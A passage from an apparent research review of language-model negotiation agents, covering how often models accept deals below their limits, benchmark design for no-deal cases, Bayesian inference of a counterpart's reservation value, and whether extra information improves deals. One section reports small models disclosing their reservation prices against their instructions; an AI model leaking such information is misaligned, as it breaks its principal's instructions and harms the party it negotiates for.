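Liang and Xu acknowledge that their loss rate does not distinguish between wrong arithmetic, a skipped check and disobedience of the prompt. For a company that has delegated its purchasing, the loss is the same in each case. The flagships' perfect record did not hold when they negotiated with flagships from other companies. In 1,440 such negotiations, three contracts lost one side money, all of them with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

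Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence about why models accept deals below their BATNA, because they had the same 13 models negotiate both a single price and contracts with several terms. When price was the only issue, 11 of the 13 never accepted a deal below their BATNA, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and ERNIE 4.5 imply about one such deal each. When the models had several terms to add up, ERNIE 4.5 went below its BATNA in 7.0 per cent of deals, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 3.9 per cent, GPT-4.1 in 3.2 per cent and Grok 3 in 3.0 per cent.

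Poor arithmetic fits this pattern better than Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that these models may be too keen to close deals. A model that closes deals on any terms should also do so when haggling over a price, and three of these four never did. The four also had the lowest scores for computational accuracy: 5 per cent for GPT-4.1, 12 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15 per cent for Grok 3 and 45 per cent for ERNIE 4.5. No other model scored below 80 per cent.

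GPT-4.1 calculated totals correctly only about one time in twenty, yet it stayed above its BATNA in nearly 97 per cent of its multi-term deals. The most likely reason is that most of the contracts it considered were far better than its BATNA, so it made the right decision even when its total was badly wrong. A model with a low violation rate may therefore be checking its offers carefully, or it may just rarely receive a bad one.

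### Holding to a stated limit under pressure

Bergemann and colleagues stated each model's limit in the prompt, so the models had almost no need to work it out themselves. When a deal was possible, each model broke its limit in fewer than 1 per cent of negotiations, and did so no more often for expensive items than for cheap ones.

Sellers had more trouble than buyers in no-deal cases. Buyers broke their limits in at most 0.4 per cent of these cases. Among the sellers, o3 never broke its limit, while DeepSeek-V3 did in 0.6 per cent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.7 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.9 per cent and GPT-4.1 in 2.3 per cent. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as a systematic difficulty with the seller's role, but their breakdown by opponent suggests that the difficulty arose mainly with one buyer.

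Each seller met five buyers over the same 200 items, so GPT-4.1's rate of 2.3 per cent means it sold below its limit 23 times out of 1,000. Its rate against o3 alone was 11.5 per cent of 200, which is also 23, so all of those sales were to o3. The same calculation shows that all 19 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's sales below its limit were to o3 too. Across the five sellers, o3 was the buyer in 50 of the 55 such sales. The role still seems to matter, since the buyers also faced o3 as a seller and hardly ever paid more than their limit.

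An average over several opponents can hide a serious weakness. GPT-4.1 never gave in to four of the buyers but gave in to the fifth in about one case in nine. A company that tested it only against those four would have concluded that the model could safely sell unsupervised.

| Test | What the model has to do to check an offer | How often it accepted less than its outside option |
|---|---|---|
| Smithline and colleagues, rigid opponent | Add up the values of its own items | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: about a quarter to a half of turns |
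| Liang and Xu, self-play | Work out expected profit under uncertain demand | GPT-4o-mini 36.2%, Qwen2.5-14B 20.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.9%; mid-tier 0.6%, flagship 0.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, several terms | Add up the value of a package | ERNIE 4.5 7.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.9%, GPT-4.1 3.2%, Grok 3 3.0%, o4-mini-high 0.4%; eight others 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, price only | Compare one price with a BATNA | ERNIE 4.5 0.9%, GPT-5.2 0.8%; eleven others 0% |
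| Bergemann and colleagues, deal possible | Compare one price with a stated limit | Under 1% for every model |
| Bergemann and colleagues, no-deal cases | Compare one price with a stated limit | Sellers 0–2.3%, buyers up to 0.4% |

The table's rows count different things (turns, deals or whole negotiations), so only large differences between them mean much. But within each study, the newer and stronger models nearly always break their limits less often. The newest models in the table date from around the end of 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, all available by May 2026. How models released since then behave is an open question.

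### Allowing for delay

A model that values every offer correctly and never breaks its limit can still lose much of a deal's value by holding out too long. In one of Liang and Xu's settings, each round of delay reduces the buyer's profit to 40 per cent of what it was. A buyer offered a profit of 500 now should refuse only if it expects a profit of more than 1,250, before that reduction, in the next round.

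In self-play, the models took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Ignoring delay, they achieved 95.4 per cent of the largest possible joint profit. When Liang and Xu discounted for the extra rounds, the figure fell to 66.2 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent in equilibrium. Qwen3-Max, which never accepted a loss when playing itself, was the slowest at 3.75 rounds. After discounting, it achieved only 50.8 per cent of the possible profit, less than any of the baseline models, including those that often agreed to lose money.

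The models responded only slightly to the cost of waiting. When both sides kept 90 per cent of their profit per round, talks lasted an average of 3.39 rounds. When the buyer kept only 40 per cent, and so lost six times as much per round, they lasted 2.63.

Some of the extra rounds probably benefited the side that insisted on them. GPT-5.2, selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did when selling to GPT-5.2, and earned 931 per contract before discounting, compared with GPT-5-mini's 680. The discount rates are also harsh for software that exchanges offers in seconds. Liang and Xu treat them as a stress test, because how much value a deal really loses with another round depends more on things like human review than on the exchange itself.

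### When no deal is possible

The most demanding published no-deal case is Site Purchase, which Zhu and colleagues used for screening. A model that only compared the price with its limit would approve the sale. To refuse, it has to infer that the two sides' demands about the use of the site make a deal impossible at any price.

Of the 232 models that took the test, 83, or 36 per cent, agreed to an impossible deal at least once in six attempts. Six attempts are too few to show that the other 149 are dependable, and some of them probably make the same mistake occasionally. A model that walked away only 90 per cent of the time would still have a 53 per cent chance of passing all six attempts, and one that walked away 95 per cent of the time would have a 74 per cent chance.

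In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found false-agreement rates close to zero. These results look much better, but the test is far easier to pass because the model only has to obey a stated price limit. A seller with a limit of 13,000, facing a buyer who will never pay more than 12,000, gets a perfect score by refusing everything below 13,000. It doesn't need to estimate the buyer's limit or recognise that the zone of possible agreement is empty. A short program that moved towards its limit and never crossed it would do equally well.

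Near-zero false agreement therefore shows that these models follow a numerical rule through a whole negotiation. This is useful to know because sellers often broke a similar rule under pressure from o3. It doesn't show that the models recognise a hopeless negotiation, or what they would do if they had to derive the limit themselves. Liang and Xu's results suggest that weaker models would do considerably worse in that case.

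It is hard to measure whether a model recognises that no deal is feasible, because talks can end without a deal when the tested model leaves, the counterpart leaves or the rounds run out. A false-agreement rate counts all three outcomes as correct. So does the Site Purchase screen, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a test of whether models recognise this. Two copies of a model that argued about land use until the last round would have passed, and so would two that saw the problem at once. Bergemann and colleagues provide a separate command for quitting, so their logs contain who left and when, but their violation rate depends only on whether there was a deal.

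The payoffs in these tests also give a model no reason to leave early. In TERMS-Bench and in the tournament of Bergemann and colleagues, ending without a deal is worth zero, no matter when it happens. A model that is free to refuse every bad offer can't expect less than zero from continuing, so by the rule at the start of this section, leaving is never better than staying. In PieArena the BATNA is worth more than zero, but its value doesn't change from round to round. A model that keeps making offers until time runs out is therefore not playing badly under these rules.

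An outside option that lost value over time would give a better test. If the seller's rival bid of 6,000 shrank by 5 per cent a round, the seller would get 5,700 by leaving after one round and about 3,780 by leaving after nine. The money lost would measure how long the model stayed in hopeless talks. An evaluator could also ask the model directly whether a deal is possible. Zhang and colleagues already collect each model's estimate of the counterpart's limit, and if a seller with a limit of 13,000 puts the buyer's limit at 12,000, that estimate implies that no deal is possible.

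Leaving as soon as a gap appears would also be a mistake, because a buyer willing to pay 12,000 may well open at 5,500.

### Missing deals that were possible

Models also make the opposite error, failing to agree when some price would have suited both sides. Zhang and colleagues report that in TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini closed only 52 per cent of the possible deals, while the strongest models closed nearly all of theirs. To earn as much as a model that closes every possible deal and takes 40 per cent of the surplus, GPT-4o-mini would have to take 77 per cent of the surplus in every deal it closed.

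A missed deal is harder to judge than a broken limit because a good negotiator misses some deals on purpose. Suppose a seller with a limit of 6,000 can make one last offer, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 7,000 or 12,000. An offer just under 7,000 always succeeds and gains about 1,000. An offer just under 12,000 gains about 3,000 on average, even though it misses half of the possible deals. Bergemann and colleagues point to a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. It implies that when each side's limit is private and a deal may or may not be possible, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade unless somebody forces the parties to take part or subsidises them.

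Deal rates need to be read together with the terms of the deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 86.4 per cent of possible deals as a buyer, the lowest rate of any model, and also took the smallest share of the surplus in the deals it made. Its deal rate was as low as 80 per cent with some of the smaller budgets, which tend to leave a narrow zone of possible agreement, and 90 per cent with the largest. The buyer with the best terms, o3, also had the highest deal rate, 98.0 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results look more like deliberate hard bargaining. As a seller, it had the lowest deal rate, 91.7 per cent, but the second-highest share of the surplus.

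Zhu and colleagues report in *PieArena* that deal rates ranged from 78.9 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 96.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 92 per cent of its price negotiations but only 81 per cent of those with several terms, whereas GPT-5.2 closed 88 per cent on price and 98 per cent with several terms. Between 7 and 8 per cent of the sessions between students and GPT-5 ended without a deal.

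One popular explanation for bad deals is that developers train language models to be agreeable. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) suggest that this training could lead a model to concede too early or to adopt the other side's view of what is reasonable. Bergemann and colleagues blame a similar mismatch between training and bargaining. If agreeableness were the main problem, the models that accept the most bad deals should miss the fewest good ones.

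The results mostly show the reverse. In *PieArena*, ERNIE 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash most often accepted deals worse than their BATNAs, and they also had the two lowest deal rates. Liang and Xu's baseline models accepted nearly all of the loss-making contracts, yet they failed to agree in 3.2 per cent of negotiations, while the flagships always agreed. Bergemann and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before training it to negotiate. It sold below its limit in 4 per cent of no-deal cases, and as a buyer it closed only 53.5 per cent of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and 57.0 per cent with o3-mini. These models seem both to accept offers they should refuse and to refuse offers they should accept. Agreeableness may still partly explain why sellers gave in to o3.

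Akçakır, of the University of California, Los Angeles, also found that models did not readily agree. In role-plays where each side had a BATNA, their success rate was 50 to 80 per cent lower without an instruction to cooperate than with one.

Some apparent failures to reach a deal are measurement errors. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 free-form negotiations with each of two models, and their software at first reported far more failures than had occurred because it missed some agreements in the text. After they audited the transcripts, one model had one failure (a success rate of about 97 per cent) and the other had two (93.3 per cent). When they required the models to exchange offers in a fixed format, both reached agreement every time.

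## Inferring the other side's reservation value from its offers

A buyer who wants to know how far a seller will come down has to work it out mostly from the seller's own offers.

### What an offer can reveal

Suppose a seller asks 140 for a used bicycle, turns down a counteroffer of 90, and then asks 126. If the seller never asks for less than its reservation value, that value is at most 126. Each lower offer reduces this upper bound, but the buyer wants to know how far below it the reservation value lies.

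The pace of the seller's concessions helps in estimating its limit. Many sellers concede less as they approach their limits, so a drop of 14 followed by a drop of 3 suggests the seller has little left to give. The seller's refusal of 90 is also evidence, because a seller with a limit of 60 might well have accepted that offer, while one with a limit of 100 would not have. The seller's wording may also hint at how rushed it is or how hard it intends to bargain.

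In the tests described in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers run by small OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, often disclosed their reservation prices early, against their instructions. A buyer that ends up close to the seller's limit in such a test may have read the number instead of inferring it. TERMS-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, prevents this by withholding the counterpart's limit from the model that writes the counterpart's messages.

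### Updating on one concession

When the TERMS-Bench program is selling, it sets each new price by moving a fraction λ of the way from its last price to its limit, then adding noise. The price never rises and never falls below the limit. λ is 0.12 plus 0.28 times the program's urgency. It is 0.10 higher for a conciliatory seller and 0.10 lower for an aggressive one, and it is reduced by an amount that grows with the tested model's own recent concessions. A neutral seller of medium urgency (0.5), facing a model that has not conceded, therefore moves 26 per cent of the remaining distance each time. After three steps it has moved about 59 per cent of the way to its limit.

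Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the first price a poor guide to the program's limit. The program opens between 20 and 80 per cent of the way from its limit to the highest price allowed, before adjustments for urgency and stance. If the highest price is 200, a seller with a limit of 60 could open at 88 to 172 and one with a limit of 100 at 120 to 180, so an opening price of 140 could come from either.

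Suppose the buyer of the bicycle thinks the limit is equally likely to be 60, 80 or 100. It knows that the seller concedes a quarter of the distance each time, and that the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. From 140, the expected next price is 120, 125 or 130, depending on the limit. The seller asks 126. The likelihood of that price under each limit is proportional to

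exp(−(126 − expected price)² / (2 × 5²)),

which comes to 0.49, 0.98 and 0.73. By Bayes' rule, the buyer multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and divides by the total.

| Seller's limit | Expected next price | Relative likelihood of 126 | Probability after seeing 126 | Probability after also counting the refusal of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 80 | 125 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
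| 100 | 130 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The new price moves the buyer's average estimate of the seller's limit only from 80 to about 82. The change is small because a difference of 20 between two possible limits changes the expected price by only 5, which is one standard deviation of the noise. If the seller conceded a tenth of the distance to its limit, the buyer would learn even less, since the same difference would change the expected price by only 2.

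The last column also accounts for the seller's refusal of 90. It uses the TERMS-Bench acceptance rule for a neutral seller of medium urgency in the first of ten rounds, with prices allowed from 0 to 200. This seller would accept 90 about 51 per cent of the time if its limit were 60, about 36 per cent if it were 80, and never if it were 100. A buyer that looked only at the prices would pick 80 as the most likely limit, while one that also considered the refusal would pick 100.

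Refusals can be even more informative in other games. In the equilibrium of Liang and Xu's game, only a low-demand buyer refuses the seller's opening contract, so a seller that began with even odds on the buyer's type can be certain of it after a refusal. But Liang and Xu don't tell their models how to update beliefs or ask them what they believe, and a seller that plays badly after a refusal may have misread it or may just have chosen a poor next offer.

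A walkout in TERMS-Bench is also strong evidence about the program's limit, because the program leaves only when the model's latest offer is beyond that limit, but the walkout also ends the talks.

### Why limit and urgency are hard to separate

The update above assumed that the buyer knew how fast the seller concedes. Without that knowledge, the buyer can infer much less from a price of 126. A seller with a limit of 60 that concedes only 17.5 per cent of the distance would also ask 140 − 0.175 × 80 = 126. Under the TERMS-Bench rule, three neutral sellers with different limits could all ask 126, ignoring noise and any reaction to the buyer.

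| Limit | Urgency | Fraction conceded each time | Second price | Third price | Fifth price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.20 | 17.5% | 126 | 114 | 97 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 23.3% | 126 | 115 | 101 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 35% | 126 | 117 | 107 |

Without noise, a third price would be enough to identify the seller's limit. Each drop is 1 − λ times the one before, so the ratio of two successive drops gives the concession rate, and the rate gives the limit. With noise of 5, the sellers' third prices are too close together to help much. The paths of the first and last sellers are about 10 apart by the fifth price, which is enough to be useful, but a buyer that waits until then has used half of a ten-round negotiation.

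The seller's stance also affects the estimate, in a direction that is easy to get backwards. At medium urgency, a drop from 140 to 126 implies a limit of about 101 if the seller is conciliatory, 86 if it is neutral and 53 if it is aggressive. The same concession implies a higher limit, which is worse for the buyer, when the seller is conciliatory, because such a seller has probably already given up a large part of what it could concede.

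The buyer can learn about the counterpart's stance from its messages. In the versions with informative wording, a conciliatory counterpart has a positive tone about 75 per cent of the time, a neutral counterpart 25 per cent and an aggressive counterpart 2 per cent. If the three stances start out equally likely, one positive message raises the probability that the counterpart is conciliatory from a third to about 73 per cent.

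The seller's offers also depend on how the buyer behaves. In the Strategic version, an aggressive seller of medium urgency stops conceding, apart from random noise, if the model, as buyer, has recently been conceding a tenth of the allowed price range with each offer. The model could easily conclude that the seller has reached its limit. In fact, the seller might still be able to concede much more, and would start conceding again if the model conceded more slowly.

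The ideal reasoner built by Zhang and colleagues handles all this by keeping a probability for each of roughly 300 combinations of limit, urgency and stance. After every move, it multiplies each probability by the chance that such a counterpart would have made that move, with that price and tone. It can do so because it knows the program's rules. The tested models know neither the rules nor which version of the counterpart they are facing, so a model can have worse beliefs than the ideal reasoner without being worse at reasoning.

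### What models report during the talks

In each round of TERMS-Bench, the model returns its decision, price and message in a fixed format. It may add an estimate of the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, which the counterpart never sees and which has no effect on the talks. Zhang and colleagues score the estimate in three parts:

- reservation-value error = |estimated limit − true limit| / width of the allowed price range;
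- urgency error = |estimated urgency − true urgency|;
- stance error = half the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities reported for the three stances and the truth, where the true stance counts as 1 and the others as 0.

The joint belief error is the unweighted average of the reservation-value, urgency and stance errors. Suppose prices can range from 0 to 200, and a seller has a limit of 80, an urgency of 0.4 and a neutral stance. If a model estimates the limit at 95, its reservation-value error is 0.075. If it estimates urgency at 0.6, its urgency error is 0.2. If it assigns probabilities of 0.5 to conciliatory, 0.3 to neutral and 0.2 to aggressive, its stance error is ½ × (0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04) = 0.39. The joint error is then 0.22, although the estimate of the limit was fairly good.

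The models' joint errors ranged from 0.212 for Grok 4.20 to 0.271 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zero is a perfect score, but the benchmark's trivial programs report no beliefs, so they provide no baseline for a poor one. A guesser that gave each stance a probability of one third would always have a stance error of 0.33. If it also always put urgency at 0.5, and true urgency were spread evenly from 0 to 1, its urgency error would average 0.25. It could then miss the limit by a tenth of the price range and still have a joint error of about 0.23, close to the middle of the models' scores. The scores are therefore consistent with models learning something about the limit and almost nothing about urgency or stance.

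Zhang and colleagues found that every frontier model's joint error stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, although one would expect estimates to improve as offers accumulate. The main reason was the error in stance, which was larger than the errors in reservation value and urgency. A model can do worse than the uninformed 0.33 on stance if it is confident and wrong, perhaps because it reads too much into the counterpart's tone.

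This is weaker evidence about reservation values than it first appears. If a model's estimate of the limit improved by 0.06 during the talks, the joint error would fall by only 0.02, and a small increase in the stance error would hide that improvement. The set of talks also changes from round to round because easy deals close early. The averages for late rounds therefore come mostly from harder negotiations and talks that end without a deal, so the average error could rise even if no single estimate got worse.

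The format of the test may also hold models back in the final rounds. Each round, the model receives only the last six rounds of prices, messages and its own actions, so the counterpart's first prices are missing by then. The inputs that Zhang and colleagues list don't include the model's earlier estimates either. A good Bayesian could manage without the old prices by carrying its beliefs forward, but a model can't do this if it has to start afresh each round.

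Models with more accurate beliefs did not reliably get better deals. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error but ranked ninth of 13 on the headline score.

| Model | Joint belief error | Average surplus share, missed deals counted as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 | 60.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.218 | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 63.9% |

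GPT-4o-mini reported more accurate beliefs than Gemini 3.1 Pro but earned less than a third as much surplus. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between belief accuracy and surplus is about 0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Because the joint error mostly reflects errors about stance, a model could also score well on beliefs but poorly estimate the other side's reservation value, which matters most for the price.

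### Estimates from a finished transcript

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model about negotiations that had already ended. Models from two families held 160 negotiations over job offers and supplier contracts, each with five issues to settle. Each side had a private table of points adding up to 100 and a walk-away value set at 30 per cent of its maximum. The researchers then froze the transcripts and had one model answer 2,880 questionnaires about them, estimating the partner's priorities and walk-away value. Because the transcripts were fixed, they could change one thing at a time, such as the answering model's own payoffs or the partner's tone, and see whether its answers changed.

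The estimates of the walk-away value were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Li and colleagues note that an agent relying on such estimates would routinely misjudge whether a deal was possible. If each side's maximum is the full 100 points, every true walk-away value is 30. Always guessing 50 would then have been more accurate, with an error of 20 points, and a negotiator that assumed its partner's limit was the same as its own would have been exactly right.

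Nearly all the estimates seem to have been too high. When Li and colleagues described the partner as senior instead of junior, the estimate rose by 1.10 points and the error by 1.09, and raising an estimate increases its error only if it was already too high. On average, the reader seems to have put the partner's limit at about 53 instead of 30. A negotiator with that belief would offer its partner far more than it needed to.

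The reader estimated the partner's limit no better when it answered as the negotiator than when it answered as an outside analyst, with average errors of 22.9 and 22.7 points. Changing the tone of the partner's messages had no clear effect on the estimate. The reader's own payoffs also made little difference to the error, which was 22.2 points when they matched the partner's and 22.3 when they were the reverse. But from the same transcripts, the reader identified the partner's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time with matching payoffs and 51.6 per cent with reversed payoffs. Li and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on its own preferences when the evidence is unclear.

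The reader model's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes. Confidence averaged 0.537 when the model identified the top priority correctly and 0.520 when it did not.

This doesn't show that models can't infer limits from offers. The true limit was the same percentage in every scenario, so the test can't show whether the estimates would have been higher for partners with higher limits. The transcripts may not have contained much evidence either. The two sides agreed 96.2 per cent of the time, after about six turns, and a partner that readily accepts 60 points reveals little about whether it would have accepted 30. TERMS-Bench tests this better because its limits vary and its counterpart concedes by a fixed rule.

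### Whether models act on the beliefs they report

In both tests, the model reports what it believes, but its report may have little to do with how it chose its offers. In TERMS-Bench, nothing depends on the estimate, so a model could choose a price by a rule of thumb and add a plausible belief. Li and colleagues raise the same problem about their questionnaires, citing a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on how people's explanations of their behaviour can differ from its actual causes.

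Evaluators could look for contradictions in the logs they already have. A buyer that estimates a seller's limit at 80 and then accepts a price of 125 with seven rounds left probably isn't using its estimate, unless it has a reason to hurry. An estimate of 130 for a seller that has already offered to sell at 126 would be a logical error.

Another approach is to extract the model's beliefs from its reasoning. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-235B in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale, and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. A second model read the reasoning behind each offer and extracted what the negotiator thought the other side wanted. These beliefs were better than chance even when the negotiator had been told nothing about the other side's preferences, so the models were inferring something from the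 conversation. The beliefs covered which terms mattered to the other side and in which direction, which is easier to infer than the worst price it would accept.

Cosentino and colleagues then compared the beliefs with the offers. Sellers' offers tended to lean towards what they thought the buyer wanted, and buyers' offers away from what they thought the seller wanted. This suggests that the beliefs and offers were somewhat connected. But a seller that was just accommodating, and afterwards explained its offers in terms of the buyer's wishes, would produce the same pattern. To show that a belief affects the offers, an experimenter has to change the belief and see whether the offers change too.

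Some designers avoid the problem by building the belief into how the agent chooses. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) describes an early version of this idea, which gave older models such as Codex worked examples of reasoning from a partner's choices to its hidden values, and then to a move. In one example, a player has picked the book over the balls nine times out of ten, so it must like books more. The model still did this reasoning in words, so it could choose a move that didn't follow from its conclusion.

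The agent in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) has less freedom to do that. It negotiates over camping supplies with an opponent who can rank its priorities in six ways. A language module judges how well the dialogue fits each ranking, a Bayesian module updates the six probabilities, and the agent uses them to score possible deals before choosing a move. An evaluator can check the probabilities after every turn and know that they affect the agent's choice.

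*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a related method that also uses the numbers in the offers. It assumes that the opponent lowers its demands over time along a known path, calculates how likely each offer would be under each candidate set of preferences, and adds a language model's reading of the messages. Like the buyer who took the seller's concession rate as known, it will make wrong estimates if the opponent concedes faster or more slowly than assumed. Both systems estimate what the opponent values most. To estimate a reservation value the same way, they would need a list of candidate limits, like the bicycle seller's 60, 80 and 100, and a way to learn the opponent's concession rate at the same time.

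## Turning knowledge of the other side into better terms

If models lose money because they estimate the other side poorly, correct estimates should improve their deals. Experimenters have tested this by giving models correct information about the other side. Some models gained a great deal, some gained nothing, and some passed the benefit to their counterpart.

### Splitting the gap to the oracle

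Zhang and colleagues compare a model's ordinary TERMS-Bench run (the base run) with the two reruns described earlier, in which it receives either a perfect reasoner's beliefs (the posterior) or the counterpart's true type. The posterior comes as a summary: an average and a 90 per cent range for the counterpart's limit, its likely urgency, and a probability for each stance. If *U* is the average payoff, the gap between the oracle policy and the base run is

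*U*(oracle) − *U*(base) = [*U*(posterior) − *U*(base)] + [*U*(true type) − *U*(posterior)] + [*U*(oracle) − *U*(true type)].

Zhang and colleagues call the three brackets inference, uncertainty and control, and report each as a share of the whole gap.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
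| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The shares must add up to 100 per cent, but an individual share can be negative or above 100. GPT-4o-mini's inference share is negative because the model earned less with the correct posterior than with its own beliefs. Claude Opus 4.7's uncertainty share is above 100 per cent because the model earned more than the oracle once it knew the true type. In the main test it earned about 73 per cent as much as the oracle, a gap of 27 points. If the same gap applies here, closing 131 per cent of it would take the model to about 108 per cent of the oracle's payoff. The control share has to be negative to bring the total back to 100 per cent.

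A model can beat the oracle partly because the oracle's grid is coarse. The more basic reason is that the oracle acts on the posterior and is never given the true type, so a model with access to the counterpart's limit has information that the oracle lacks.

The oracle earns more than Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 while facing the same uncertainty, although Zhang and colleagues describe both models as limited by uncertainty. Comparing the oracle with the model in the posterior run is fairer, since both then work from the same estimates. The share of the gap that remains is the sum of the uncertainty and control shares, which is 82 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, 99 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 106 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Correct estimates alone therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap for each of these models.

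The rest isn't all due to bad strategy, because the oracle also knows the program's rules, including how likely the program is to accept any given price. A model that learns only that its counterpart's urgency is 0.6 can't tell what that implies for the next offer. A small inference share also doesn't prove that the model had already inferred well. Even a perfect posterior can leave a wide range of possibilities. After a new price and a refusal, the bicycle seller's limit could still have been 60, 80 or 100.

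### What the limit alone is worth

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini increasing amounts of information about the counterpart and ran 720 episodes at each level. The scores below are average surplus shares from the runs without written messages, with missed deals counted as zero.

| What the model knows | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.8% | 20.1% |
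| The program's rules | 61.0% | 16.5% |
| Also which version of the program it faces | 60.8% | 14.1% |
| Also the counterpart's urgency and stance | 63.6% | 14.5% |
| Also the counterpart's limit | 96.7% | 18.2% |

Giving GPT-5 all the information except the other side's limit raised its result by about 8 points, and adding the limit raised it by another 33. Once a model knows the limit, it only has to offer a price just inside it and wait. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the last row as a ceiling, since the model can reach it by using the limit it was given instead of reasoning.

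When GPT-4o-mini knew everything, its reported beliefs were almost perfect, with a joint error of 0.006, but it still closed only about 59 per cent of the possible deals and took 31 per cent of the surplus in those. A transcript from the main test suggests why. As the seller, GPT-4o-mini opened at 90 to a buyer who would pay at most 51.6, refused to lower its price, and walked away after one counteroffer. It didn't know the buyer's limit in that case, but knowing it would be little help to a model that bargains this way.

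All 13 models, even the strong ones, earned less when the program's messages hinted at its stance (the Candid and Expressive versions) than when it used the same pricing rules but muted the hints (Taciturn and Strategic). Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each lost about 6 percentage points of surplus. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly wording led the models to concede too much and that pressure also hurt their bargaining. When the experimenters removed the messages, Opus and Grok each took about 4 percentage points more of the surplus in the deals they made.

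### Knowing what the other side values

In the experiments that Cosentino and colleagues published in May 2026, the information was about priorities instead of limits. A buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each side has its own random weights for these terms. Its score for a contract is the weighted sum, rescaled so that its ideal contract scores 1 and its walk-away point scores 0. The walk-away point is the worst contract that its permitted ranges allow, so almost any deal scores higher than walking away.

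Qwen3-235B played both sides, and Cosentino and colleagues then repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. An informed model received a list of the other side's preferences, ranked as critical, important or flexible. Its instructions were to always demand something in return for whatever the other side badly needed. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

| Who knows the other side's priorities | Qwen3 buyer | Qwen3 seller | No deal | DeepSeek buyer | DeepSeek seller | No deal |
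|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

Informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.05 to 0.07, whichever model played and whether or not the buyer had a list of its own. The seller's own score was 0.01 to 0.04 lower each time, although any one of these drops could be due to chance. Informing the buyer had no consistent effect on the buyer's score.

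These scores cover only the negotiations that ended in a deal, so they don't show that Qwen3 also failed to reach a deal more often when only its seller was informed (22 failures, compared with 13 when neither side was informed). If each failure counts as zero, the buyer's average barely changes, from 0.57 to 0.56, while the seller's drops from 0.39 to 0.31. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer still gains when failures are counted this way.

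In completed deals, the buyer's and seller's combined score was higher when the seller was informed, so the information did help the models find better contracts. But an informed seller can create value and still end up worse off. Suppose an extended warranty costs the seller 300 and is worth 1,000 to the buyer. Including it makes the contract worth 700 more to the pair. If the seller includes it for free, the buyer gains 1,000 and the seller loses 300. If the seller raises the price by 700 in return, the buyer gains 300 and the seller gains 400.

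The sellers mostly gave such things away. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior got an average price within $1,000 of what other sellers got. This happened even when neither side had a list, so the information didn't cause the pattern, but sellers with the information knew more precisely what to give away.

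The models had read the lists of the other side's preferences. In one trace, an informed buyer noted before any offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers' accuracy on the seller's five strongest preferences had passed 0.7, though informed sellers were slower to bring up the buyer's preferences. Since the answers were in the prompt, this is evidence of reading more than of inference, but it rules out the simplest explanation for the poor results, that the models overlooked the lists.

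### Whether concessions bought anything

To see where the information was lost, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same model's previous one and computed two quantities:

- concession towards the counterpart = the sum of max(0, *d* × Δ) over the terms whose value to the counterpart the model mentions in its reasoning;
- own gain = the average of *s* × Δ over the model's own highest-weighted terms.

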